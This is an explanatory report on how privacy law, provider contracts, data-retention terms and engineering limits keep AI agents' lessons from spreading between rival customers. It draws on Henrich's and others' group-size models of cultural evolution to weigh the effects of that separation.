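# Privacy, contract and secrecy limits on pooling what AI systems learn across customers

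## How a lesson learned in one AI deployment could reach another

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell many organisations the use of the same AI model. The running copies of that model start out identical, but each works separately with one customer's files and tools. What a copy learns during a job normally stays with that customer or disappears. Pooling means making what the AI learned for one customer available to others. Engineering, contracts, privacy law and customers' wish to keep secrets from competitors all limit pooling.

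A *provider* is the company that supplies the model or a product built on it. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or task. A *deployment* is one customer's use of the model, with that customer's data, tools and settings, and it can include hundreds of instances. Many customers share the provider's machines, and engineers call each customer organisation a *tenant* because the service keeps its data separate from the others', like flats in a building. An *agent* is an instance that works through a task in steps, running programs and reading the results before it chooses the next step.

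In an invented example, two rival banks, Alder and Birch, use agents that run on the same model from the same provider. On Monday an Alder agent is repairing a payments program that relies on a widely used, free software library. The library has an undocumented fault. When the connection drops in the middle of a batch, it reports success even though the last record never arrived. The agent discovers this after three hours and many failed tests. The fix is one extra line of code that counts the records received and resends any that are missing. On Tuesday a Birch agent runs into the same fault.

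The agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its work on Monday, including every step, tool result and outcome. It contains Alder's source code, server names and perhaps some account numbers. The lesson can be stated in two sentences without naming any bank.

### Why the agent at Birch starts from nothing

A model can hold knowledge in its *weights* or in its *context*. The weights are numbers set during training and shared by all instances of one version. Anthropic calls the knowledge in them parametric memory, and explains that the model picked up the facts it can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text. The context is the text the model can read during one task, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its own tests. Anthropic likens it to working memory.

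Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so Alder's three hours added only to the context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface through which programs reach Claude is stateless, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation again with each request. Once Alder's software stops sending the transcript, the model has no record of the fault. An optional feature, still in beta, holds the conversation on Anthropic's side but deletes it within an hour of its last use.

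Alder can easily fix this forgetting within its own deployment, though doing so does not help Birch. Alder's agents can write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next job. Anthropic offers a memory tool for this, and according to its *API and data retention*, the notes are kept in storage that the customer controls.

### Four routes from one bank to the other

The provider could train its next model on Monday's trajectory. It would have to store most of the record, along with some sign of whether the work succeeded. Its training software would read that record, and so might the staff who prepare the data. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes one way to turn the record into a change of weights, called on-policy self-distillation. The provider takes the model at the end of the session, with everything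 it read still in its context, and trains the model without that context to make the same predictions. If this worked for Alder's session, the new model would identify the library as a possible cause of the problem without being prompted.

A single session, though, gives a model little to learn from. The essay argues that training needs so many examples that the products which learn from use have each had to learn one thing from millions of users. It roughly compares what Llama 3 70B, an open model, stores while reading with what it stores from training. While the model reads, each token (a word or part of a word) adds 320 kilobytes to its temporary store. Training leaves about 0.075 bits per token in the weights, since 70 billion weights of 16 bits each are shared among 15 trillion tokens of training text. The first figure is some 35 million times the second. That ratio compares storage,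 not useful knowledge, so it only suggests why one session has little effect on the weights and doesn't prove anything about Alder's in particular.

The wait is also too long for Birch, which needs the fix on Tuesday. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of that model's training data and 1 September as its release date, a gap of at least two months. For the previous model, *Claude Fable 5* gives January and 9 June, a gap of at least four months.

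A *shared memory*, meaning a store of written lessons that more than one user's agents can read, is much quicker. *cq*, a Mozilla.ai post about an open-source tool of the same name, describes the process. An agent queries the store before starting unfamiliar work. It might find another agent's note that the payment service Stripe returns a success code when it refuses a request because of excess traffic, and puts the error in the message body. The agent then has this warning before it writes any code. An agent that finds something new proposes a note, and other agents confirm it or flag it as out of date. Alder has to store only two sentences in the shared memory. The trajectory stays with Alder, and the AI provider need not keep anything. The other agents and whoever reviews the notes can read them, and the delay is a few minutes plus the review.

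Whether a lesson reaches another customer then depends on who may write to the store and who may read it. *cq exchange* introduces Mozilla.ai's hosted version, which has private areas for each user and a public commons that any agent can query. At launch, only Mozilla.ai staff could add to the commons, so Alder's note would have stayed in Alder's private area, where Birch's agents could not read it.

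Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, went further in June with a public exchange for agents, also in beta. Its announcement gives an example close to the case of the two banks, in which an agent in San Francisco spends 20 minutes on a bug that an agent in London solved five minutes earlier. The example is only an illustration, and the company doesn't say how often this happens. An agent that solves a new problem drafts a post and is instructed to show it to the person in charge of the agent. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that publication requires review and approval, and that every contribution is tied to a human account. The delay is therefore largely the time someone at Alder takes to approve the post. For companies that would not approve public posts, Stack Overflow sells a private version that keeps lessons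 inside the firm.

A third possibility is that the provider's staff might notice the fault in aggregate summaries of how customers use the model. Anthropic built a system called Clio to produce such summaries. *Clio* (2024) describes how it works, as does *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private details could leak from it. A language model first reads each conversation and extracts a few attributes, such as topic and language, under instructions to leave out personal information. The system groups similar conversations into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster. Analysts then browse the clusters, from broad categories down to narrow ones. The provider must hold the conversations long enough to process them, and software must read them all, but people see only the summaries.

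The safeguards that protect Alder also hide its lesson. Clio removes clusters that contain few conversations or few users, and *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the threshold. Monday's discovery is in a single conversation, so it would surface only after dozens of others had met the same fault. Somebody at the provider would then have to recognise it and act, for example by adding a warning to the instructions that every instance receives.

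According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company took about a month to fix the first of three faults in its own servers. The fault began on 5 August. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and did not deploy a fix until 4 September, even though the fault had affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic put more of the blame on its noisy quality tests, so privacy explains only part of the delay. A rare fault in somebody else's library would be even harder to spot.

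The oldest route, which needs no AI company, is for an engineer at Alder to write up the fault and send it to the library's maintainers or post it publicly. Outsiders see only what Alder chose to write. If the report goes online on Monday afternoon, a Birch agent with a web search tool can find it on Tuesday, before anyone has repaired the library. But someone at Alder has to think the fault is worth reporting, and Birch's agent has to search at the right moment. A repaired library would make that search unnecessary, though the timing of the repair depends on the maintainers.

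### Permission to keep, to inspect and to train

A customer can grant or refuse three permissions over its data separately, though arguments about AI and customer data often confuse them. *Retention* is keeping the customer's inputs and outputs for some time, for any purpose. *Inspection* is letting people, or automated classifiers that look for signs of misuse, examine them. *Training use* is using them to change a model's weights. Providers also separate these permissions in their own documents. OpenAI, for example, lists each of its interfaces with one column for training, another for the logs it keeps to detect abuse, and a third for the data a feature must store to work.

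Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, with listed exceptions, but it can still inspect them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across many related requests while the content stays on machines the customer controls. OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, but its staff do not see the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* instead requires customers using its most capable models, called Covered Models, to accept 30 days of retention, on the ground that some attacks become visible only across hundreds of requests. Some eligible customers may still use several of these models without retention for a limited time, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

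| Arrangement | What the provider keeps | Who or what can examine the content | Training use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: standard API | Abuse logs, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI, to enforce its policies | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | Encrypted logs | Automated systems; people only where the law requires it | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI: ZDR with monitoring on the customer's machines | Nothing, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse material | Automated systems; people only for those images, or where the customer shares content | Only if the customer opts in |
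| Anthropic: Covered Models | Prompts and outputs for 30 days, longer if flagged or if the law requires it | Automated systems; a few approved reviewers, whose access a log records | Only with express permission |

A customer who permits training usually has to permit storage too, because a provider can hardly train on data it has not kept. OpenAI bars accounts with zero data retention from opting in to share data for training. On its consumer plans, Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. A customer can also permit training without much thought. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company does not train on commercial customers' conversations by default, but may do so when a customer reports a bug or presses the feedback button. If Alder's engineer reported the three lost hours to Anthropic in either way,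 the session could be used for training.

Birch gains nothing from retention alone. The provider may hold Monday's trajectory for a month, or until Alder deletes it, but the lesson cannot reach the weights unless the provider has permission to train on it, and no engineer there will read about the library unless human inspection is allowed. The shared memory and the bug report need none of these three permissions, because Alder itself writes the lesson down and sends it out. Even a bank with the strictest zero-retention arrangement could use both.

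### Institutional and technical limits

An *institutional limit* is a barrier that comes from contract, law or a customer's choice. A *technical limit* is one that would remain even if every customer agreed to pool what their AI systems learn. To tell them apart, suppose that all the provider's customers, including Alder and Birch, had signed a general consent to pooling beforehand.

General consent would change little about the training route by Tuesday. The provider would have the trajectory and the right to use it, but the next model would still be months away. Statistics would improve a little because the provider could lower Clio's privacy threshold, but someone would then have to pick one useful cluster out of a great many. The shared memory would change most. Alder's agent could leave its note on Monday, and Birch's could read it the next morning. Even there, consent would not be enough.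 Mozilla.ai kept outsiders from writing to its commons because it had not finished building a procedure to review their contributions. The bug report needs only Alder's agreement, so general consent would not affect it.

For this lesson and this deadline, then, the main limits are institutional. But the example favors that conclusion, because the lesson is short, easy to check and about public software. The essay on Patel's site doubts that notes can convey skills at all, and compares the attempt to teaching the saxophone by handing each beginner the notes that the last beginner took. If Alder's agents spend a year getting better at tracing failed payments, that skill won't fit in two sentences. It would have to reach Birch through training, and consent alone does not make training fast or sensitive enough. The essay expects providers to overcome this and AI to learn from all its users, which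 would leave contracts, law and secrecy as the main barrier. The kind of limit that keeps a lesson from Birch's agent therefore depends on how much of what agents learn can be written down, like the library fault, and how much is a skill, like playing the saxophone. It also depends on whether Alder would agree to share either.

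## What models of group size and connection predict for separated AI copies

As long as Alder and Birch keep their agents' lessons private, neither bank benefits from the other's discoveries. How much this slows AI progress depends on how much learners gain from belonging to a large group. Dwarkesh Patel expects pooled experience to become the main source of improvement. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he describes how this might work by the end of 2027. An AI spends a week on a project, and if the user approves of the work, the provider trains what the AI learned into the shared model. Each user's AI then also improves from the model's work with "all the other users in the world".

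Patel's forecast resembles the *collective brain* hypothesis, which holds that a human society's technology depends on how many people learn from one another, as well as on individual ability. If AI copies learned from every user at once, they would form a far larger collective brain than any human society. Contracts that keep customers' data apart would split it into smaller ones.

Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, propose a looser arrangement in which many small AI systems learn independently and request knowledge from one another when they need it. The researchers expect the group to learn faster than a single system and to survive the failure of some members. But they leave open what the systems should share and when, and they assume that no system tries to undermine another, which is doubtful for the agents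 of two rival banks.

Some lessons would also be of little use to other customers. Patel notes that much of what an AI must learn on the job is specific to one organisation, such as how the organisation's systems fit together. The models below concern skills that are useful to everyone.

### Why an isolated group can lose skills

The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built an influential mathematical model of group size to explain why the Tasmanian toolkit was so small. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanian bone tools had become rarer and vanished about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools had improved slightly.

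In the model, each of *N* people has a level of skill at a craft, such as making nets. Every generation, learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short because they can't work out every detail by watching, but a few surpass that person through luck or experiment. Henrich draws the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The most common result is α below the skill of the person copied, and β measures the spread of the results.

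Two effects determine what happens to the group's average skill:

- Learners gain by copying the best person instead of an average one. In a group of *N*, the best person stands about β ln *N* above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- Learners lose through imperfect copying. The average learner falls short of the best person by α − 0.577β. This is a little less than α because the long upper tail pulls the average up. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes with the Gumbel distribution.

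Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The average rises only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). Skills that are hard to copy have a high ratio of α to β and need a large group to sustain them, while easy skills survive in small groups. This fits the contrast between Tasmania's bone and stone tools. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of the island's roughly 4,000 inhabitants were effective learners of any one craft.

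### Ten thousand learners, together and apart

If α is 8 and β is 1, in arbitrary units of skill, the threshold is about 1,670 learners. In a single group of 10,000, the best person is 9.2 above the average and the average learner falls 7.4 short of that person, so the group gains about 1.8 per generation. If the same people are split into ten isolated groups of 1,000, the best person in each group is only 6.9 above the average. Learners there still fall 7.4 short of the best person on average, so each group loses about 0.5 per generation.

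Group size matters because improvements are rare. With these values, a learner has roughly one chance in 3,000 of surpassing the person copied. About three people do so in each generation of the large group, and everyone in the next generation can copy the best of them. In a group of 1,000, seven generations out of ten produce nobody who matches the previous best, and the skill is gradually lost.

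The benefit of size grows slowly, because each tenfold increase in *N* adds the same 2.3β to progress per generation. Dividing a population into *k* equal groups therefore reduces each group's progress by β ln *k* per generation, whatever the value of α. The copying loss α determines whether the groups still make progress after that reduction.

| How 10,000 learners are divided | Change per generation if α = 8, β = 1 | Change per generation if α = 0, β = 1 |
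|---|---|---|
| One group | +1.8 | +9.8 |
| 10 groups of 1,000 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 100 groups of 100 | −2.8 | +5.2 |
| 1,000 groups of 10 | −5.1 | +2.9 |

The right-hand column is closer to how AI agents work, at least for some lessons, because computers copy files exactly and all instances of one model version have the same weights. If copying loses nothing, separation slows progress but doesn't reverse it. Ten groups advance at 76% of the speed of a single group, and a thousand groups at 29%.

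### How AI agents differ from Tasmanian toolmakers

For AI agents, α is the gap between what Alder's agent can do and what Birch's agent can do after receiving the lesson. The gap is almost zero for the warning about the payments library, but could be large for a skill that is hard to convey in notes, such as tracing failed payments.

Perfect copying also creates a problem that the right-hand column doesn't show. In Henrich's model, skill improves because learners' results vary, and perfect replication makes both α and β zero. The change in skill is then zero for a group of any size, because ten thousand perfect copies of the best agent are no better than that agent. The calculation with α = 0 and β = 1 therefore needs another source of variety. AI agents have some, since customers give them different tasks and one model can take different steps on two attempts at the same task. But instances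 with identical weights probably resemble one another more than human learners do, so a thousand of them at one bank may be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent learners.

Tasmania also had nothing like a model release. Each time a provider releases a new model, every customer can move to the same higher starting point, however isolated its agents have been. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks apart. If the newer model already does everything that separated agents have learned since the last release, separation has slowed customers' progress for twelve weeks at most. But if the new model lacks some of those lessons, Alder's agents can carry them forward in their notes from one version to the next, and the difference between Alder and Birch can keep growing.

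Agents may also fail to use the best lesson available. Henrich considers learners who copy the most skilled person only a proportion *p* of the time and otherwise copy their parents. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation by *p*, which slows any change but does not move the threshold. By analogy, AI agents that consult a common store one time in four, and otherwise rely on their own deployment's old notes, would improve at a quarter of the speed.

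The equation sets no ceiling on skill, but many practical problems have one. Once an agent has found the extra line of code that fixes the payments library, a better fix is hardly possible, so more learners add nothing. Separation then means repeated work. If ten banks each spend three hours on the fault, 27 of the 30 hours are wasted, but no bank ends up worse at programming.

### Evidence on group size

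Comparisons of real societies give the hypothesis some support. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared ten island populations and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding groups. A similar comparison of 34 hunter-gatherer societies did not find it. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since better tools can feed more people. Henrich acknowledges that population and technology affect each other.

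Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, points out that everyone in Henrich's model can learn from everyone else. When Baldini divided the population and gave learners realistically small networks, total population had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions. The size of each learner's network and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more. By the same reasoning, a provider's having millions of users would do little to improve an agent's skill if the agent could read the notes of only ten others. A searchable store of all the notes could remove that restriction.

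Experiments can separate cause from effect because researchers assign people to groups. In a 2013 experiment described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his team asked 366 male students to draw arrowheads or fishing nets in a computer game. The students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and after each of 15 rounds they saw their teammates' designs and scores. Groups of 8 and 16 produced the best tools, with little difference between the two sizes. But Andersson and Read reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups had done worse. While that dispute stands, the experiment is weak evidence that larger groups make better tools, and even its original result suggests that the benefit levels off early.

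Another team, led by Michael Muthukrishna, compared people who could learn from five predecessors with those who could learn from only one, on tasks that included tying complex knots. The groups with five predecessors made markedly more progress, according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*.

A later experiment had the opposite result. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to make paper planes. Each student inspected one, two or four planes by members of the previous experimental generation and then built one. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in chains with one predecessor. It did not reliably change with two or four, even though those students had seen better planes at the start. Students in every condition tended to copy good planes more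 closely than bad ones, but those who saw more planes copied less accurately overall, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

Differences in how people chose whom to copy may explain the conflict. Fay and colleagues made their students look at every plane, including the poor ones. They note that participants in Muthukrishna's experiment and in the arrowhead game could pick out the most successful designs and ignore the rest. For AI agents, this suggests that the value of a shared memory depends on how well it ranks and filters its contents, since an agent that has to read ten thousand unsorted notes could do worse than one with a single good note.

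Critics have also challenged the theory itself. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they copy. Henrich had tried a different distribution of skill, the logistic, and reached the same qualitative result. This only partly answers the objection, because the upper tails of the two distributions fall away at a similar rate, and large groups are valuable because of that tail. If skill had a firm upper limit, extra learners would eventually stop helping.

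In 2016 Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological evidence does not support the hypothesis either. According to a later review cited by Fay and colleagues, the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on making stone tools, clothes and canoes, some of them more complex. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied to the critics in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) explains one defence, which is that the theory concerns the *effective* population, meaning the people who share information. Studies that count the inhabitants of one territory and ignore their contacts with neighbours can miss the effect.

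Henrich's comparison of Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, illustrates the point. The Fuegians lived in a colder place than the Tasmanians and had similar animals to hunt, but they were at least twice as numerous and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. They had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn bark canoes. Climate is therefore an unlikely explanation for Tasmania's small toolkit, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of contact from the effects of all the other differences between the two places. The defence also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because archaeologists can rarely measure how much prehistoric groups shared. Sharing is easier to measure among AI agents, because access settings show which agents can read which store.

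### Why some separation can help

People who can all see the current best solution tend to adopt it and stop looking for others. The work discussed so far ignores this effect and assumes that more connection is at worst harmless. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested whether the effect matters when progress requires combining different ideas.

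In the experiment, 144 students played a computer game about developing a remedy for a virus. Each player had 72 attempts and mixed three ingredients at a time. Certain mixtures produced a new, more powerful ingredient and opened one of two lines of development, A and B. Players could advance three steps along either line. To reach the fourth step, they had to combine the third ingredient from line A with the third from line B.

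Half of the students played in fully connected groups of six and saw everyone's results after each attempt. The others played in groups of six split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts they saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three attempts and then returned.

The 12 fully connected groups did better early on but produced their best remedies after only 35 attempts on average. Six of them found the third ingredient on line A and four found the one on line B, but none found both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both, and all seven combined them. The better a group's remedy became, the less reason its members had to try the other line, where their first remedies would score lower.

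The game was designed to reward variety, and copying a discovery was easy. In an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, better-connected groups did better on a different hard problem. Players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump to any point at any time. Derex and Boyd argue that technology rarely allows such jumps, because most inventions depend on earlier ones. If they are right, whether full connection does harm would depend on the task. Agents looking for a known kind of software fault might do best with every available note, while agents designing a new payments system might benefit from several independent attempts.

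*Divide and conquer* simulates the balance between variety and loss among 600 learners, who lived in one group or in 5, 10 or 60 equal ones. They invented new items, copied others with some errors, and occasionally visited another group. When an invention needed no variety, the undivided population reached the highest complexity. In other runs, learners needed a variety of items to advance. Five groups of 120 did best when building on an item at the fifth level of complexity required eight different items, and ten groups of 60 did best when it required thirteen. Sixty groups of ten could not retain complex inventions, because too few learners saw each one before it was lost to copying errors.

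Visits helped only while they were rare. As the researchers raised the chance of a visit in each time step from 1% to 10%, the groups became more alike and their inventions became less complex.

Exact copying would make some separation more attractive for AI agents than it is for people. A small group that stores its inventions in files need not lose them, which removes one disadvantage of separation. Exact copying would also remove a source of variety from an undivided population. In the simulation, a low rate of copying errors sometimes helped a single large group, because a learner who failed to copy an item properly could end up on a new line of development.

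However, separated AI agents may not differ enough to benefit. Of the five partly connected groups that failed in Derex and Boyd's game, three failed because all three pairs happened to choose the same line. Students choose differently partly because they are different people. Agents at Alder and Birch start from the same weights, so they may well choose the same line even if neither can see the other's work. A new release could also make agents that had begun to diverge similar again.

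The benefit also depends on contact. Until the visits began, no pair in the game could use what another had discovered. A contract that forbids all pooling preserves any differences that develop between Alder's agents and Birch's, but it also stops anyone from combining them. The public bug report is more like an occasional visit, since it passes on one discovery and leaves each bank's other methods unchanged.

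Groups can maintain variety without secrecy. Derex and colleagues point out that specialisation also keeps people on different paths, and that discoveries can still pass between fields. Physicists' work on nuclear spin in the 1940s led to magnetic resonance imaging, which then helped doctors and biologists make discoveries. Banks, hospitals and engineering firms already give AI agents different work. A provider with permission to pool could also show its highest-rated notes to only some agents, so that the others kept trying alternatives. It could then let the two groups compare results every few weeks, which agents under a strict ban on pooling cannot do.

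## What provider contracts allow, and how they have changed

Alder and Birch buy their agents on business terms, under which the provider does not train models on a customer's data unless the customer agrees. Personal accounts with the same providers usually have the opposite default. For example, GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from 24 April 2026 it would train AI models on what individual subscribers type into Copilot, its coding assistant, and on Copilot's answers, unless they opted out. Businesses that buy Copilot for their staff remained exempt.

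### Terms in late 2026

The table shows the terms for business customers, and its last column covers individual plans. An API is the interface through which a customer's own software uses the model.

| Service and date of terms | Training on business data by default | Standard retention | ZDR | Individual plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, 23 November 2026 | No, unless the customer opts in | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it | With OpenAI's approval | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro: training unless the user opts out; no ZDR |
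| Anthropic API, 10 November 2026 | No, unless the customer gives express permission | 30 days for Covered Models; for other models, see below | On request; for Covered Models, only if Anthropic authorises it | Claude Free, Pro and Max: training unless the user opts out; five years' retention with training, 30 days without; no ZDR |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise, 24 April 2026 | No | Depends on the customer's Data Protection Agreement | Not part of the April announcement | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+: training unless the user opts out |
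| Claude bought through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service, 10 November 2026 | Amazon's or Google's terms apply | 30 days for Covered Models, in the cloud company's systems; otherwise Amazon's or Google's terms | Amazon's or Google's terms apply, within Anthropic's rule for Covered Models | – |

Anthropic's default data retention for its less powerful models is unclear. Anthropic states that it does not keep conversation content by default except for Covered Models, but its "Standard data retention" setting keeps data for 30 days. It advises customers who are unsure whether they have zero data retention (ZDR) to check their contract or ask their account representative.

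ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, points out in *No Model Training on Enterprise and API Data by Default* that OpenAI makes its no-training promise to businesses on a public web page. Whether a customer could enforce the promise depends on the data processing agreement it has signed. Web pages also change often. ConductAtlas counted 26 changes to OpenAI's documents in one 30-day period around May 2026. It recorded only a small change to this promise, in which OpenAI dropped the name of one product and a repeated "by default".

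### What each clause closes and leaves open

The promise not to train stops the provider from using Alder's session to train its next model. Information from the session can still spread through the shared memory and the bug report, because the promise restricts the provider, not the customer. The provider can also keep compiling summaries of how customers use the model, unless another clause prevents it.

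Either bank can opt in to training on its own data, but every customer would then benefit. If Alder opted in and Birch refused, both would use the new model, and Birch would gain from Alder's session without contributing one of its own. Anthropic's exception for feedback can release a single session for training even if the bank has never agreed to training in general.

Safety exceptions let providers keep data that a customer expected them to discard. Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, even under zero data retention (ZDR). It also keeps its safety classifiers' results for ZDR customers, according to its help pages. OpenAI may withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. The customer's content then falls under either Private Retention, which stores it in encrypted logs, or Safety Retention. OpenAI can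 impose Safety Retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content.

These clauses permit storage, and sometimes inspection, but not training. Even if Alder's session set off a classifier by mistake, a reviewer looking for signs of an attack would have no reason to pass on a fix for a software library. Both companies also keep data longer when the law requires it. In 2025, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs. Such an order extends retention but doesn't give the provider permission to train on the data.

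Providers have more freedom with usage statistics. OpenAI's terms separate a customer's content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, billing records and support requests. OpenAI uses system data to manage and operate its services. ConductAtlas notes that the no-training promise does not settle whether such usage data is also exempt from training. A provider could perhaps learn from this data that payments work often takes a long time, but not which library is at fault. To identify the library, it would need software that reads conversations, as Clio does. Under ZDR the provider has no stored conversations for such software to read, so ZDR almost completely prevents the provider from learning from summaries of them.

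Removing personal details, by contrast, could leave a lesson like Alder's intact. GitHub filters sensitive data from individual users' sessions and, where possible, removes identities or combines records before training. The name of a faulty library doesn't identify anyone, so it could pass through these filters unchanged, as could a clever method that Alder would prefer to keep from Birch.

### Features that zero retention cannot cover

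An agent that has to remember its work usually needs stored data, and many of the features that store data fall outside ZDR. At Anthropic these include:

- batch processing, which runs large numbers of requests in the background and keeps the data for 29 days;
- code execution on Anthropic's machines, which keeps data for up to 30 days;
- uploaded files, which stay until the customer deletes them or they expire;
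- Managed Agents, a service that keeps the full transcript of an agent's session until the customer deletes it.

OpenAI's list is similar. ZDR does not cover its stored conversations, searchable document stores or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a version of the model further on the customer's own examples. If Alder wanted to fine-tune a model on its agents' best work, it would have to leave ZDR for that data, even though Birch would never see the result. Zero retention therefore makes some kinds of learning harder within one bank as well as between banks.

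Alder's agents can still keep notes with Anthropic's memory tool, which is compatible with ZDR. If they reached a shared memory outside the bank through Anthropic's MCP connector, which links Claude to outside services, Anthropic would keep the data under its standard policy, because ZDR doesn't cover the connector. The bank could avoid this by having its own software send the query, but the operator of the shared memory would still receive the text under its own terms.

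An engineer could give up zero data retention (ZDR) for some data without noticing, because Anthropic lets ZDR customers use features that store data and treats each use as a choice to give up ZDR for that data. But for customers with its arrangement for American health records, Anthropic's systems reject most requests that use a feature the arrangement doesn't cover.

ZDR coverage also varies within one company. Anthropic switches it on separately for each organisation on an account, so a bank that sets up a new organisation for a subsidiary has to request it again. Anthropic's chat products for teams and enterprises are not eligible, apart from the coding tool Claude Code, which has a separate arrangement. A bank could therefore have zero retention for the agents that repair its payments program but ordinary retention for staff chats about the same repair.

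The terms for individual features change too. In June 2026, Anthropic listed prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text twice, among the features that might override ZDR. By November, the company had marked prompt caching as eligible for ZDR, on the ground that the feature holds only a processed form of the text in memory and deletes it after a short time.

### When a cloud company resells the model

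Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The choice determines which company is the *data processor*, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor for its own API, one of its services on Amazon's cloud, one on Google's, and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. The cloud company is the processor for Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages.

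Suppose Alder uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Birch buys it directly from Anthropic. The two banks' agents may have identical weights, but different companies handle the records of their work. Anthropic says that when a Covered Model requires data retention, data from Bedrock stays with Amazon. Even if both banks gave Anthropic permission to train on their data, Anthropic would not have Alder's trajectory unless Amazon's terms allowed someone to transfer it. A general consent to pooling would therefore need to cover resellers as well as the model's developer.

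Software firms that build products on Claude also have contracts with their own customers, which can limit pooling. The data company Snowflake, for example, told Anthropic that it promises all its customers to keep their data confidential. If Alder bought a coding agent from such a firm, the firm's contracts with Alder and with Anthropic would both have to permit pooling.

### How training terms changed from 2023 to 2026

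OpenAI says it does not train on data that customers have sent through its API since 1 March 2023 unless they opt in. This rule was still in its terms in November 2026, so business customers have had the same default for more than three and a half years.

Some providers have changed their terms for individual users to allow training on their data by default. Anthropic did this for consumer chats in 2025, and GitHub followed with its individual Copilot plans in April 2026, in both cases letting users opt out. GitHub's change covers prompts, answers, code snippets and the surrounding context. Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub collect this data for product improvement did not have to opt out again. Opting out later stops only future collection.

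GitHub says it does not train on code stored in private repositories. But when a user works in one with Copilot switched on, Copilot receives pieces of that code, and GitHub may train on them. It may also share the data with its parent, Microsoft, for training, but not with outside AI companies for their own training. If an Alder engineer had fixed the payments program with a personal Copilot Pro account, some of the bank's code could have entered GitHub's training data. The exemption for businesses would not have applied, because it depends on the account, not on whose code it is.

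ChatGPT has a similar division. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read excerpts from real conversations, summarise what the user wanted and rate several possible answers from one to seven. A filter first removes names and other identifying details, although OpenAI admits that it misses some. The setting that makes conversations eligible for this review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. It is off for Enterprise, Business and Edu accounts, according to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, a Czech article on the same investigation. Turning the setting off protects only new conversations.

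On individual plans, permission to train can include permission for strangers to read a user's conversations. Even with that permission, useful lessons may not spread. The contractors were trying to make ChatGPT flatter users less, use fewer emojis and write in a more restrained style, so a software fault that a user had discovered would not particularly interest them.

These changes have split customers into two groups. Providers can train on data from individuals who keep the default settings, and everyone who uses the next model may benefit, including businesses. Data from business deployments stays out of training unless the customer chooses to allow it. The lessons that companies' agents learn in long, complicated jobs are therefore the least likely to reach the model's weights.

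### The 2026 dispute over retention

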